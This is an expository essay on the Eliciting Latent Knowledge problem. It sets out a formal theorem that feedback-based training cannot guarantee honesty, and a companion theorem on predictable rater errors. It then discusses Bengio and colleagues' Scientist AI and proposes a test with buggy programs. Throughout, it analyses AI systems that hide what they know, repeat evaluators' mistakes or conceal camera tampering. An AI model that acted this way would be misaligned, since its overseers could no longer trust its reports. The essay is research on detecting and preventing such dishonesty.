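A system may also have learned something that its answers don't reveal. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) considers a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The model has to represent the tampering to predict the picture, but people who see only the picture would not know about it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

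Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a formal definition. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world, given what it observes:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible ŷ

An honest answer can be false. A football referee who believes a mistaken linesman and gives a player offside is honest but wrong.

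An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer its evaluator would believe. Evaluators can't always tell the two apart in training. Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which its developers also see. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can reward an answer about sunshine only by comparing it with what they infer from the reports.

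Suppose the developers always infer correctly during training. After release, a thermometer sticks at a high reading. The AI learns of the fault, but the people who would judge its answers do not.

| Situation | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training: warm, dry and sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| After release: overcast, with the thermometer stuck | Overcast | Sunny |

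The main theorem is that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. It assumes that the evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training, and that, as far as the developers know, the training strategy could produce any agent that performs optimally in training.

The proof compares two goals:

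U = 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y given the evidence, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's, and 0 otherwise

Since the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is optimal for both U and Ũ during training. An agent that pursues Ũ perfectly in every situation therefore also performs perfectly by U throughout training, so an indifferent training strategy may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator would be wrong, this agent repeats the evaluator's mistake, although its own model contains a better answer.

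A companion theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Under some technical conditions, every agent that maximises the training reward is then dishonest, because it earns more reward by repeating the mistakes than by reporting its own best guess. Many raters prefer answers that agree with them, which would be a mistake of this kind. Random errors need not have this effect, since the agent can't predict them.

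The main theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce a simulator. It also doesn't rule out strategies that use more than behaviour. With complete feedback, for example, people could directly reject the goal of matching the evaluator, if they could recognise it inside the system. A model of the evaluator's beliefs would let the learner correct for known errors, but only as far as the model is right.

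### Whether the theorem covers Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues say in one sentence that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, citing a 2025 description of the design. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly addressed ELK, because a network could contain beliefs that never appear in its verbal output, but they maintain that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

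The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A Predictor that repeated people's mistakes about sunshine would be dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition but would endanger no one. The theorem rules out only certainty, so it is compatible with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad Predictor. The disagreement matters when the guardrail relies on an answer that evaluators would get wrong.

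Whether the impossibility theorem applies depends largely on the condition of indifference. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimises, for every question in a given set. Under such an objective, a Predictor that reported the probability that Ana would praise the program as the probability that the program is correct would score worse than an honest one. Training would then not be indifferent between them, so the theorem would not apply.

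However, nobody can look up the correct posterior for an unobserved statement. A real training process would have to check the Predictor indirectly, by whether its answers agree with the records and with one another. If a simulator could pass all these checks, training would again fail to favor the Predictor over it. Requiring a unique minimum therefore assumes that designers have already solved the problem Friedl and colleagues describe, though it does show what a successful objective would have to do.

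Scientist AI also has no evaluator who grades its answers, and the record that Ana praised a program is true even when her praise is mistaken. But the labelling step has a role similar to an evaluator's, since it determines which statements the Predictor must accept as facts. If it regularly labelled one kind of false claim as a fact, the Predictor would do best by learning what the labelling step accepts. This closely resembles the companion theorem about predictable mistakes.

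Friedl and colleagues consider agents that give a single answer, whereas the Predictor gives probabilities. This other difference between the papers probably matters less. Some scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting its real probabilities, but they need somebody to find out what happened, so they can't be applied directly to the questions that nobody can check.

Bengio and colleagues expect simplicity to favour honest answers. If a compound has some property, that one fact explains the measurements, the papers in several languages and the remarks of people who never met. A Predictor that took "the compound has this property" to mean something else would need a more complicated explanation. This argument is persuasive where measurements are plentiful. But most of the records are things that people said, so the Predictor already needs a good model of what people say. "Informed people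 would say x" may then be almost as simple an explanation as "x is true". Where direct evidence is scarce, as it is for people's intentions, the records may fit both explanations equally well.

Their argument that safety doesn't depend on solving ELK has a similar weakness. They reason that a hidden plan to cause harm would either appear in the Explainer's statements or require many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. But an evaluation simulator makes coordinated errors without any plan, because it answers as evaluators would and is therefore wrong in the same direction on every question the evaluators misjudge. In the chatbot example, if experts would misjudge all 10,000 exchanges for the same reason, the share of dangerous Predictors would be close to the share of simulators, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

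Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but expect the consistency checks to make it rare. They also note that their estimate of how rare it is could be wrong if harmful errors had little effect on the training objective. Friedl and colleagues' proof covers an extreme case, in which the simulator and the honest agent do equally well throughout training.

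### What a test would look like

Neither paper reports an experiment, but both suggest some. Bengio and colleagues propose asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and checking whether the answers differ where they should. They would also rephrase and translate the questions, and include subjects where the training data contain mostly claims. Friedl and colleagues suggest an experiment with an agent that judges whether code is correct. People label its training examples correctly, but it later judges programs with bugs too subtle for people to find.

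Researchers could combine the two ideas by training a Predictor on easy programs with the results of running them, and on harder programs with only reviewers' comments. They would then ask the Predictor about new programs that had a subtle bug but passed review, without giving it the test results.

| Question | Honest Predictor | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What will this program output for this input? | The faulty output | The faulty output |
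| Will a reviewer approve the program? | Probably | Probably |
| Is the program correct? | Probably not | Probably |

The question about the output checks whether the Predictor can detect the bug. If it predicts the output a correct program would give, it may have approved the program because it missed the bug. If it predicts the faulty output and still calls the program correct, it has failed to report something it had worked out.

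Researchers would have to repeat the training many times, because both theorems concern the range of systems that training might produce. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar search for dangerous Predictors among those with nearly the same training score. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, though a search that found none would not prove it. They add that early experiments could start from an existing language model, although the finished design would not.

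Such a test would show whether separating claims from facts produces honest answers more often than training on approval does. It could use only questions whose answers somebody can eventually check, such as the output of a program. A Predictor that answered all of these honestly might still simulate its evaluators on questions nobody can check, and the guardrail would sometimes have to rely on those answers.
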